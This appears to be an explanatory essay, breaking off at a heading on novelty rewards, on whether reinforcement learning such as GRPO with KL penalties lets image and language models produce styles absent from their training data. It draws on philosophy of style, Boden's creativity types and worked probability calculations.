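# Whether reinforcement learning lets generative models produce styles absent from their pre-training data

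## What it means for a style to be absent from the training data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text, images or other data and then produces new examples of the same kind. Language models such as the one behind ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney and DALL·E are generative models. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2024) defines the idea in terms of probability. An unknown process produced the training data, with a distribution $P_{data}$. The model is a second distribution, $P_{model}$, which mimics the first closely enough for its samples to pass as further draws from the same source. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) notes that descriptions for the general public require outputs to be new as well as similar to the training data. A single output can be both, as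 when a model fitted to photographs of faces produces the face of a person who does not exist. But a model that mimicked its data perfectly would not produce a new way of depicting faces, because it would reproduce only the ways already in the data.

Developers often follow this imitation with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not they resemble anything in the original data. Whether reinforcement learning can lead a model to styles of image, prose or reasoning that the model did not learn by imitation depends partly on how training works and partly on what "style" and "absent" mean.

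### Imitation and reward

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. During this stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people wrote. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training data, guided by their captions. The resulting model is called the base model, and any later training is called fine-tuning.

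In supervised fine-tuning, developers choose further examples for the model to imitate, and those examples can supply a new style. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image model on photographs alone, then fine-tuned it on a small set of paintings for each of 17 artists, averaging about 22 paintings per set. They compared the results with those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator whose training data included a great deal of art, when it was given only the artist's name. For closeness of style, 76.2% of participants preferred the model that had started from photographs and learned the style from the paintings.

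During reinforcement learning, the model receives prompts but no paintings to learn from. It produces several complete outputs, or rollouts, for each prompt. Each rollout gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A small run in *CreativeInstruct* (2026), for example, generated eight rollouts at a time for 1,000 steps.

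Scores are mainly of two kinds, learned rewards and verifiable rewards. No simple program can check whether a picture of a lighthouse in a storm is attractive, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of pictures and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its prediction is a learned reward. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, developers can run the code to check it, and a score based on such a check is a verifiable reward. CodeRL, one of the systems that Franceschelli and Musolesi survey, based its reward on whether programs passed unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does. Verifiable rewards can also be used outside mathematics and code. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) turns creative association into a game with checkable outcomes, which removes the need for human ratings.

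Neither kind of score shows the model what a better output would look like. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the model has already produced, so a new style must appear in the rollouts, at least faintly or in part, before a reward can strengthen it. Many developers also add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity*, Franceschelli (2025) still considers reinforcement learning the more promising route to creative machines. Pre-training only teaches a model to copy its data as accurately as possible, whereas a reward can express goals that no example in the data illustrates.

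### What counts as a style

The art historian E. H. Gombrich, in the encyclopedia entry *Style*, defines style as any "distinctive, and therefore recognizable" way of doing or making something. The philosopher Nelson Goodman adds in *The Status of Style* (1975) that "many works on many matters may be in the same style". In prose, style shows in features such as sentence structure, alliteration and a preference for certain kinds of words. A habit of reasoning can also be a style, as it would be if a language model began every problem, in algebra or in law, by writing down a wrong answer and arguing against it.

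Gombrich and Goodman disagree about whether style requires choice. Gombrich would have preferred to keep the word for cases where the maker could have done otherwise, and a strict reading of this would make "the style of a model" a loose expression. Goodman rejects the idea that style depends on an artist's conscious choice among alternatives. His position is more useful for machines because an observer can check for style in the works themselves.

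Recurrence is the hardest part of the definition to meet, since a single strange picture is not a style. Karl Sims's 1991 computer-art program displayed twelve images at a time, and a person picked one or two to "breed" the next generation. Its mutations could nest one image-making program inside another, so a descendant might look nothing like its parent. William Latham's program allowed only small changes, such as a new parameter value, and its images surprised him but still looked like his work. The philosopher Margaret Boden discusses both programs in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). She grants that Sims's program transformed individual images but doubts that it transformed styles, because it could not sustain one. Similarly, a model that gives a weird result for one prompt and an ordinary result for the next has not sustained a style.

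### Four senses of "absent"

In the strictest sense, a style is absent if the data contain no example of it. This is hard to guarantee even when the dataset is built for that purpose. Ren and colleagues began with a collection of photographs, in which 315 of 10,000 inspected images contained some artwork. They removed images whose captions mentioned art, and then images that an automatic measure placed close to art-related terms. After this filtering, roughly 70 in 10,000 images still contained some artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. At that rate, about 65,000 images with artwork would remain in the final set of 9.11 million.

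In a looser sense, a style is absent if examples exist but are rare or unnamed. The model may have learned the look, but users can't ask for it because no caption connected it with a word.

A style can also be absent as a combination. The data contain every ingredient many times over, but never together.

Finally, a style can be absent in the sense that the base model has a negligible probability of producing it, which is a property of the model rather than the data. If each output has probability $p$ of showing the style, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent outputs is $1-(1-p)^N$, so whether $p$ is negligible depends on $N$. A model's accessible support is the set of outputs it can produce in practice within $N$ samples.

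An invented style, "chartstitch", illustrates the differences. Whether the picture is a portrait, a teapot or a street scene, every surface has the depth contours of a nautical chart, and every shadow is made of rows of red embroidery stitches. Suppose the training data contain thousands of nautical charts, thousands of photographs of embroidery, and forty chartstitch pictures that a textile student uploaded under titles such as "Untitled 7". Then suppose someone deletes those forty pictures and trains the model again.

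| Sense of "absent" | With the student's forty pictures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| No example in the data | Not absent | Absent |
| Examples rare or unnamed | Absent | Does not apply |
| Ingredients never combined | Not absent | Absent |
| Negligible probability under the base model | Depends on the prompt and the number of samples | Depends on the prompt and the number of samples |

In the bottom row, how often the base model produces the style depends on the prompt. Given "a portrait", it might produce chartstitch once in a billion attempts. Given a prompt that spells out the contours and the red stitches, it might do so once in five, even without the student's pictures. If reinforcement learning then made every portrait come out in chartstitch, it would be true both that the style had no precedent in the data and that the base model could already draw it. To decide whether the training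 "created" the style, people would first have to agree on which of these they meant.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden's three kinds of creativity help to place these cases. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploration finds unnoticed possibilities within an accepted style. Transformation alters or drops one of the rules that define the style, making previously impossible ideas possible. Franceschelli gives free verse and abstract painting as examples of transformation. Boden's shorter essay, *Creativity in a Nutshell*, connects each kind with a different sort of surprise: an outsider winning the Derby at 100 to 1, a pretty village that was on the road map all along, and an idea that seemed impossible until somebody had it.

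Chartstitch without the student is a combination. Exploration yields new works in an old style, so an unprecedented Impressionist harbour scene, however good, is not evidence of a new style. Transformation is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether a machine could have invented Impressionism. Boden concedes that the boundary between exploration and transformation is blurred, because even a trivial change of rule permits something that was not possible before, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

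Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. A style's absence from the training data establishes only that it is new to the model. For example, a way of carving that one village practised and nobody photographed would be new to the model even though it already existed.

Experimenters have borrowed this vocabulary but use it inconsistently. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, uses "explorative" for harder versions of familiar problems. Reinforcement learning helped a good deal with those, modestly with problems that required combining learned strategies, and hardly at all with problems that required a new kind of solution. *CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark that also scores combination and exploration separately, uses "exploratory" for a leap into low-probability regions of what the model has learned. That is close to the probability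 sense of "absent", and a much larger departure than exploration in Boden's sense, which follows known routes. The two works' results on "exploration" therefore concern different abilities.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents built on language models can combine and explore but cannot transform, partly because a language model is a probabilistic model of existing human language. That description is reasonable for a base model but less so for one that has since had reinforcement learning, because its probabilities no longer simply track human text. The paper also calls testing for transformation an open and possibly unsolvable problem, which makes it difficult to support a categorical claim that agents cannot transform.

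### Branwen's case against stumbling on a new style

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist who writes about AI, wrote *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?* in 2022, soon after OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2. Branwen treats a style as a real visual system and gives several reasons why ordinary use of the program should not produce a new one.

A user cannot ask for a new style, because it has no name. The style is also unlikely to appear by chance, because the program either generates something close to the most plausible image for a prompt or samples roughly in proportion to its training data, which by definition do not contain the style. Branwen guesses that it would appear in "1 in millions or billions" of images. Even if it did appear, nobody would recognize it. Had Impressionism never existed, a user who generated van Gogh's *Starry Night* would think it a "weird blobby effect"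 and generate something else. A user who did like the picture would still have no way to extract its style and apply it to another subject.

The step from "not in the data" to "extremely rare" is weak because it treats having no examples as having negligible probability. The chartstitch case shows that a style with no examples can have more than negligible probability once a prompt names its ingredients. Branwen partly admits this later in the essay, saying that an image model's internal space is so large and flexible that a new style may lie quite near the familiar ones. The guess also covers a wide range. If one image in a million has a new style, three million images have about a 95% chance of including at least one example; at one in a billion, the chance is about 0.3%. OpenAI had already reported millions of DALL·E 2 images by then. At the optimistic end of the range, a new style had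 probably already appeared, and the argument depends entirely on nobody having noticed it.

Reusing a style is no longer difficult. Midjourney introduced style-reference codes, short numbers that each stand for a particular look, and *Stylecodes* (2024) reports that people share them widely on social media. In *A Style is Worth One Code*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2025) built an open system that turns an arbitrary number into a style. They first trained a "codebook" of 1,024 entries that describes an image's style while discarding most of its content. A second model learned which sequences of entries tend to occur together, and it generates a new sequence of 196 entries from a starting point set by the user's number. An image generator then draws any subject in that style. They tested 500 numbers with four images each. On an automatic measure of stylistic similarity, images from the same number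 scored 0.60, against 0.47 for Midjourney, though Midjourney's styles differed from one another slightly more. A user can therefore apply the same unnamed look to different subjects. The scores do not measure how far each look is from the styles in the training images, so it remains unclear whether any of them is new in a stronger sense than chartstitch.

Branwen's argument is about sampling from a model without training it further. Reinforcement learning changes how likely the model is to produce each output. The 2022 essay, whose final answer is "maybe", lists training on people's preferences among the ways one might deliberately pursue new styles.

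### Whether a pattern is enough

By 2026 Branwen was objecting on different grounds. *Style-Aware Generative Models* accepts that image generators can, in some sense, produce every possible style, because almost any image has a near-exact representation inside them. In Boden's terms, every village is already on the map, and the open question is which roads the model will ever take. But Branwen now denies that producing a look amounts to inventing a style. On this view, a style has a place in history and includes names, rivalries, institutions, and the artists and audiences who adopt it, as well as images and techniques. Even the notorious "Shrimp Jesus" look of one generator became a style only when people looked back over the pictures and named it, and the generator could not produce the reaction that would follow once the look grew boring. Branwen proposes training models on the dates of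 artworks and simulating artists, critics and audiences, so that a look could gather followers and opponents and last long enough to be named.

The history of art gives this view some support. Boden points out that van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime, and that the value of a creative idea depends on social judgement. But some styles were named only later, by people who disliked them. According to Gombrich's entry, "Gothic" began as a label for the supposed barbarism of those who destroyed Rome, and pupils of the painter Jacques-Louis David coined "Rococo" around 1797 to mock the taste of an earlier generation. The rooms they mocked had already looked that way for decades, so it would be odd to think that the name created the style.

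The philosophers Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, draw a distinction that removes much of the conflict. They separate general styles, such as Impressionism, from the individual style of one artist. A work belongs to a general style if it has the right artistic properties, whatever its history. Individual style does depend on history, because in their view it expresses the ideals the artist had for the work. They leave open whether a computer's output can have individual style. But to count as having produced a new style, a training run only needs to produce a general one, which is a systematic visual or verbal pattern that holds across subjects. People adopt and name styles afterwards, and no training method could do that for them.

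Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, tested the pattern view by training a network to paint using only their own photographs. The network selected brushstrokes, and a simulated brush turned them into a picture. A second network then reconstructed the original photograph from the painting. Training rewarded paintings that allowed an accurate reconstruction and kept some direct likeness to the photograph, while a limit on stroke complexity prevented the brush from printing pixels. The paintings had a consistent painterly style across subjects as different as a dandelion and a pigeon. The method was not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, since the error signal passed directly through the simulated brush, and the researchers' brush design and realism setting shaped the result. Still, the style came from the simulated brush and the training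 objective, not from any painting in the data.

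## How reward changes a model's probabilities

Branwen guesses that a model with fixed weights might produce a new style once in millions or billions of images. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine a model's probabilities. Reinforcement learning keeps changing them, so a style that starts at one in a million may become more common. The model usually has to produce the style during training for its probability to rise, and the size of the rise depends on how strongly the reward favours it.

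### One training step

Suppose a language model that is learning to solve mathematics problems very occasionally starts by writing down a wrong answer and arguing against it. Its developers have it write 16 solutions to one problem. The solutions differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Fifteen solutions start in the usual way and score 0. In the sixteenth, the model starts with a wrong answer, argues against it and reaches the correct one, which scores 1.

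The training algorithm then compares each solution's score with the group's. The average score is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful solution an "advantage" of 3.87 and each failure an advantage of −0.26. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the successful solution's tokens more likely and the failures' tokens less likely.

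Every token in the successful solution gets the same advantage, so the procedure doesn't identify the wrong-answer opening as the reason for the success. If the opening helps, it will appear in successes more often than in failures over many problems, and the small changes to its probability will add up. Otherwise the changes will tend to cancel, although a useless habit can still become more likely by chance.

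If all 16 solutions fail or all 16 succeed, none is better than the rest, so the model can't learn from the group. The training runs in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) therefore used only rollouts with a nonzero advantage. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes the same difficulty with hard problems, where most rollouts score 0 and the model can learn little from the group.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

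Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a complete output and $\theta$ the weights. The model produces $y$ in response to $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. For a language model, this probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in $y$, each conditional on the tokens before it. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward, the model's average reward on the prompt is

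$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights increases this average fastest. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, it can take the form of an average over the model's own outputs, which is the policy-gradient formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

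The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over outputs sampled from the model, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, since probabilities sum to 1, but it makes estimates from a few samples much less noisy.

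*DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that supervised fine-tuning has a gradient of the same form, except that the outputs come from a dataset instead of the model, and each output has a coefficient of 1 instead of the advantage.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the 16-solution example. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used it to train its reasoning model R1. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the quantity that GRPO maximises. In the notation used here, it is

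$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right],$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

- $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, and $r_i$ is its reward. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts and groups of rollouts.
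- $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that wrote the rollouts, and $\pi_\theta$ is the version now in training. Their ratio $\rho_i$ corrects for the difference between them.
- $\epsilon$ limits how much a single batch of rollouts can do. The "clip" function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, so a good rollout gets no further push once its probability has grown by a factor of $1+\epsilon$.
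- $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's outputs. It is zero when the model matches the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and grows as they move apart.
- $\beta$ sets the price of that divergence. The product $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL penalty.

The ratio is necessary because developers reuse rollouts. As *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, weighting by $\rho_i$ approximates an update on rollouts from the current model. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and uses its prediction as the baseline, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO runs often take far more samples per prompt because the advantage depends entirely on how a rollout compares with the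 others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question, and Guo and colleagues used 16.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty makes it possible to calculate where training would end if it worked perfectly. Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The base model gives output $y$ the probability $p_0(y)$, and the task is to choose new probabilities $q(y)$ that maximise

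$$\sum_y q(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

while summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint, the derivative with respect to $q(y)$ must be zero:

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}+1\right)-\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $q(y)$ gives $p_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ times a factor that is the same for every output. The factor only has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

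$$q^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}p_0(y')\exp(R(y')/\beta).$$

Each output starts with its base probability, and the reward multiplies it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use this result to work out when a rare output $a$ overtakes a common output $b$. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

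$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

A style is a set of outputs and not a single output, but the same equation holds for two sets if all the outputs within each set earn the same reward. Suppose that the wrong-answer-first style has a base probability of one in a million, that every output in the style earns 1, and that everything else earns 0. For even odds, the reward term has to cancel a disadvantage of $\log(999{,}999)\approx 13.8$, so $\beta$ must be $1/13.8$, or about 0.072. Small changes around that value make a large difference:

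| $\beta$ | Factor by which the reward multiplies the style's odds | Share of outputs in the style at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | about 1 million | about 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The model rarely writes in the style when the penalty is 0.1, but almost always does when the penalty is halved to 0.05. Someone who saw only the two trained models could easily conclude that the second had learned to do something the first could not.

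Published coefficients can't be applied directly to this table, because GRPO rescales rewards by their spread within each group, and the version in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the tokens of an output. They still suggest that the penalty seldom keeps a well-rewarded style rare. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04, and Guo and colleagues used 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Taken at face value, a coefficient of 0.001 would let a reward advantage of 1 overcome odds of about one in $10^{434}$.

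### When the penalty is weak or absent

Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest trained model every 400 updates, which loosens the penalty further. If each 400-update stretch reached its optimum, the second would start from $p_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ and multiply it by the same factor again, so the exponent after $n$ stretches would be $nR(y)/\beta$. At $\beta=0.2$, the one-in-a-million style would make up 0.015% of outputs after one stretch and about 77% after three. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates, or 26 stretches.

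Some developers drop the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). Training then has no single optimum. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, any mixture of correct answers earns the maximum, whether the model writes them in plain English, in telegraphic fragments or after first giving a wrong answer. The mixture that emerges depends on which outputs appeared early in training and how the network generalises from them. A style can therefore spread without earning more reward than other styles, because no penalty discourages it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

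Shrinking the penalty towards zero is not quite the same as removing it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Invisible Leash* that, as the penalty shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model with its incorrect outputs removed and the relative probabilities of its correct outputs unchanged. A new style can therefore remain rare even if it succeeds far more often than ordinary solutions. Suppose one in a million of the base model's solutions gives a wrong answer first, and that such solutions succeed 80% of the time, compared with 20% for ordinary ones. Removing the failures raises the style's share only fourfold, to four in a million.

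That calculation assumes that the model can learn to produce only correct solutions in either style, which may not be possible on a hard problem. If training could change how often the model uses each style but not how often each succeeds, the unfamiliar style would have an average reward advantage of 0.6, and a $\beta$ of about 0.043 would bring it to even odds. A reward for correctness therefore favours an unfamiliar way of reasoning only until the familiar way succeeds every time.

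Even without a penalty, clipping slows the rise of a rare output. With $\epsilon=0.2$, it removes the incentive to raise a rewarded output's probability by more than a fifth in one batch, so going from one in a million to one in two would take at least 72 such increases. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, Guo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10, which permits an elevenfold increase, so six would be enough. Neither setting affects a style until the model first produces it.

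### How long a rare style takes to appear

The formula for $q^*$ compares all possible outputs, but training uses only the outputs that the model happens to sample. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, each round of sampling produced 8,192 rollouts. If the style had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, it would take 122 rounds on average to first appear, or about 1,950 weight updates at 16 updates per round. There is a 37% chance that the style would still not have appeared by then, and a 95% chance of seeing it would take about 366 rounds.

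The run had 650 rounds, or 5.3 million rollouts. A style with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout would almost certainly have turned up, probably about five times, while a one-in-a-billion style would have had about a 0.5% chance of turning up at all. Branwen's "millions or billions" therefore includes both styles that a large training run in 2025 would probably sample and styles it would probably miss.

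These figures assume that the style's probability stays the same until the style first appears. It may fall, because reinforcing ordinary solutions takes probability from other outputs. If the style's probability halved every 50 rounds, the chance that it would ever appear would be only about 45%, however long training lasted. Mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few similar ones, can remove a style before it is ever rewarded.

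A style also needs more than one appearance to become common. In the simplest model, with a separate adjustable number for each style, the average update to a rewarded style's number is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the style's current probability. The update is about 250,000 times smaller when that probability is one in a million than when it is one in two. GRPO partly offsets this by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a lone success a large advantage. Even so, a rare style should remain too rare to notice for a long time and then quickly become dominant.

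### The support argument

Wu and colleagues base a theorem on the need for sampling. If their argument is right, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can't discover any solution outside the base model's support, which is the set of correct outputs to which the model gives a probability above zero for a given prompt. The trained model starts out identical to the base model. An output with zero probability never appears among the rollouts, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, and its probability is still zero after the update. The same reasoning applies to every later update.

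A base model gives every string of tokens some probability, even a proof of a theorem that nobody has stated or a novel in an invented dialect. This is because its last layer is a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is never zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. The theorem about zero-probability strings is still correct, but the model itself has no such strings, although they can arise in sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each point before choosing among the rest. A style that has to begin with one of the discarded tokens has no chance of appearing.

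Wu and colleagues therefore also define an empirical support, which counts only outputs with a probability above some small threshold, such as one in 10,000. The threshold is based on the number of samples. If a kind of output never appears in 8,192 samples, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below about one in 2,700, but can't conclude much more. This definition is closer to what matters in practice, but a threshold for single outputs is too strict. A 500-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a total probability of about $3\times10^{-151}$. The threshold would therefore exclude almost every long output, including ordinary ones that the model routinely produces. It is more useful to measure the total probability of all the outputs that share a style.

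They also prove a limit on how far training can raise an output from below the threshold. If the trained model has stayed within a KL divergence of $\delta$ from the base model, and $\tau$ is the threshold, one further reward-weighted update without added exploration can give the output a probability of at most

$$e^{1/\beta}\,\big(\tau+\sqrt{2\delta}\big).$$

The limit doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the probability stays negligible under typical settings. With a very mild reward effect ($1/\beta=1$) and a divergence of only 0.01, the limit is already 38%. At the $\beta$ of 0.072 from the example above, it is far above 100%, so it doesn't rule out any probability.

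The revised paper makes weaker claims. It shows that reweighting the base model by a correct-or-incorrect reward multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor of at least 1, so a solution's probability can rise from below the threshold to above it. It also corrects the original claim that such training always makes outputs less varied. If the base model gives a rewarded output a probability of 0.1 and training raises this to 0.5, the outputs become more varied. They become less varied only if the probability rises well past 0.5.

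### Outputs that training never sampled

The step from "never sampled" to "unchanged" would be sound if each output had its own entry in a table and training edited one entry at a time. A neural network has no such table. The same weights contribute to every output, so an update on one output changes the others too. For a small update on a sampled output $y$, the effect on an output $z$ that nobody sampled is approximately

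$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The dot product at the end measures how far the changes that favour $z$ coincide with the changes that favour $y$. If they largely coincide, rewarding $y$ makes $z$ more likely as well. If they conflict, it makes $z$ less likely.

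*DeepSeekMath* describes a model whose reinforcement learning used only questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks. Its scores on two Chinese benchmarks also rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%, even though it never attempted those questions during this stage of training. This shows that shared weights can make correct answers more likely even when the model hasn't sampled them in training. The model was already good at the Chinese questions, however, so the result doesn't show that shared weights can enable a model to do something it could hardly do before.

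A style that a model has never sampled during training can still become more common if the reward favours its features separately. Chartstitch, the invented style, combines the depth contours of a nautical chart with shadows of red embroidery. Suppose a base model draws contours in one picture in a thousand and stitched shadows in one in a thousand, independently, so that both appear together in one in a million. If the reward favours each feature on its own, training raises each to one picture in ten, and the two remain independent, then one picture in a hundred will be in chartstitch. This can happen before the model has drawn a single chartstitch picture for the reward to score. However, real features may not stay independent, and a network might just as well learn to use only one of them at a time.

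The support argument applies fully when the model gets reward only for the complete style. If contours alone and stitches alone both score 0, and no rollout has both, every advantage is zero. The reward then doesn't change the shared weights, so there is no learning that could generalise to the complete style.

### Accessible support and its four regimes

Li and Liu replace strict support with accessible support, which in their version depends on the number of samples and on limits on search, further training and distance from the base model. They use it to distinguish elicitation, which makes behaviour within the accessible support more reliable, from creation, which brings behaviour from outside it within reach. People often confuse the two when a model improves. Either can produce a large jump in a test score, so the jump alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

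They distinguish four regimes, according to where the behaviour stands before training:

| Regime | In the base model | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common, and well represented in the examples or preferences used for training | Stabilise it |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but complete instances appear with enough sampling | Select the rare instances and reinforce them |
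| Barrier-crossing discovery | Reachable only through a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Change how the model generates attempts, for example with search, tools or rewards for steps |
| Unsupported | Out of reach | Bring in new information, data or a different model |

The first two count as elicitation. In the third, which Li and Liu treat as creation, the trained model can produce something that ordinary sampling could not. They define the fourth by a probability of zero, but a softmax never gives exactly zero, so in practice it has to mean a probability too small for the output to turn up in any feasible number of samples.

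Li and Liu acknowledge that the classification depends on the rollout budget. A one-in-a-million style is in the tail for a run of 5.3 million rollouts but probably out of reach for one of 8,000, so whether the same change in a model counts as elicitation or creation could vary between laboratories. Anyone who claims that training created a style therefore has to state how extensively they searched for it in the base model. Repeated-sampling tests try to do this.

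An output's probability also doesn't show whether it lies in a tail or behind a barrier. Six steps that each succeed one time in ten have the same one-in-a-million chance as a single leap, and if only the final result earns a reward, the difference doesn't affect training. But the six steps can also be rewarded individually. A model rewarded for the first step needs about ten attempts to find it, instead of about a million to complete all six.

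Li and Liu consider the objection that reinforcement learning does create abilities, since checking an answer is often much easier than demonstrating how to find it. They accept that it can contribute to creating them, but they credit the whole system, in which search, interaction or new information exposes the successes that the reward then selects. This understates what ordinary training on the model's own rollouts can do. Suppose one habit appears in a thousandth of the base model's outputs, and a second habit appears in a thousandth of those and nowhere else. If the first habit is rewarded and becomes nearly universal, the second rises from one in a million outputs to one in a thousand. A round of 8,192 rollouts would then contain about eight examples of the second habit, without any separate search procedure. *DeepSeekMath* reports a result consistent with this. When fine-tuning on correct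 solutions, sampling them from the current model was no better at first than sampling them all from the initial model, but it was clearly better later, once the two models had diverged.

Mastering each skill separately does not guarantee that a model can learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining simple skills. Some versions performed every skill reliably but did not improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations, enough for complete solutions to appear at least occasionally, reinforcement learning produced substantial gains. This corresponds to the chartstitch case in which only the whole picture earns a reward. Developers can supply a few complete examples, as Qu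 did, or use staged rewards or novelty bonuses to change what the model tries and what earns credit along the way.

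## How training can be made to search further

Exploration is anything that makes a model try outputs it would not ordinarily produce. Sampling is already partly random, and developers can increase the randomness. They can also reward variety, search through many candidates before choosing one, or give credit for partial progress so that each round of training starts closer to the goal.

### Noise, temperature and entropy

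A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. A temperature of 1 gives the probabilities the model learned, and a higher temperature makes them more equal.

Raising the sampling temperature makes a single unlikely word much easier to reach, but a style needs related unusual choices in the right places, and the ones a higher temperature adds are independent of each other. Suppose that at each point in a 500-token answer the model gives one sensible token a probability of 0.999 and one strange token 0.001. At a temperature of 1, about 61% of answers contain no strange tokens. At a temperature of 2, the strange token's probability rises to about 0.031, so a typical answer contains about 15 of them in random places, and only about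 one answer in six million has none.

An entropy bonus changes the training instead of the sampling. Entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs. With a bonus of size $\alpha$, training maximises the average reward plus $\alpha H(\pi)$. This is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every output the same probability, so the optimum no longer depends on the base model:

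$$\pi^*(y)\propto\exp(R(y)/\alpha).$$

If training maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, two outputs with equal rewards end up equally likely, even if one started with a probability of one in a million. That would help rare styles, but also gibberish. Suppose a million good outputs earn a reward of 1 and $10^{100}$ bad ones earn 0. For the good ones to make up at least half of what the model produces, $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.0046. With a larger bonus, training would need some other way to exclude nonsense.

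### Rewards for novelty

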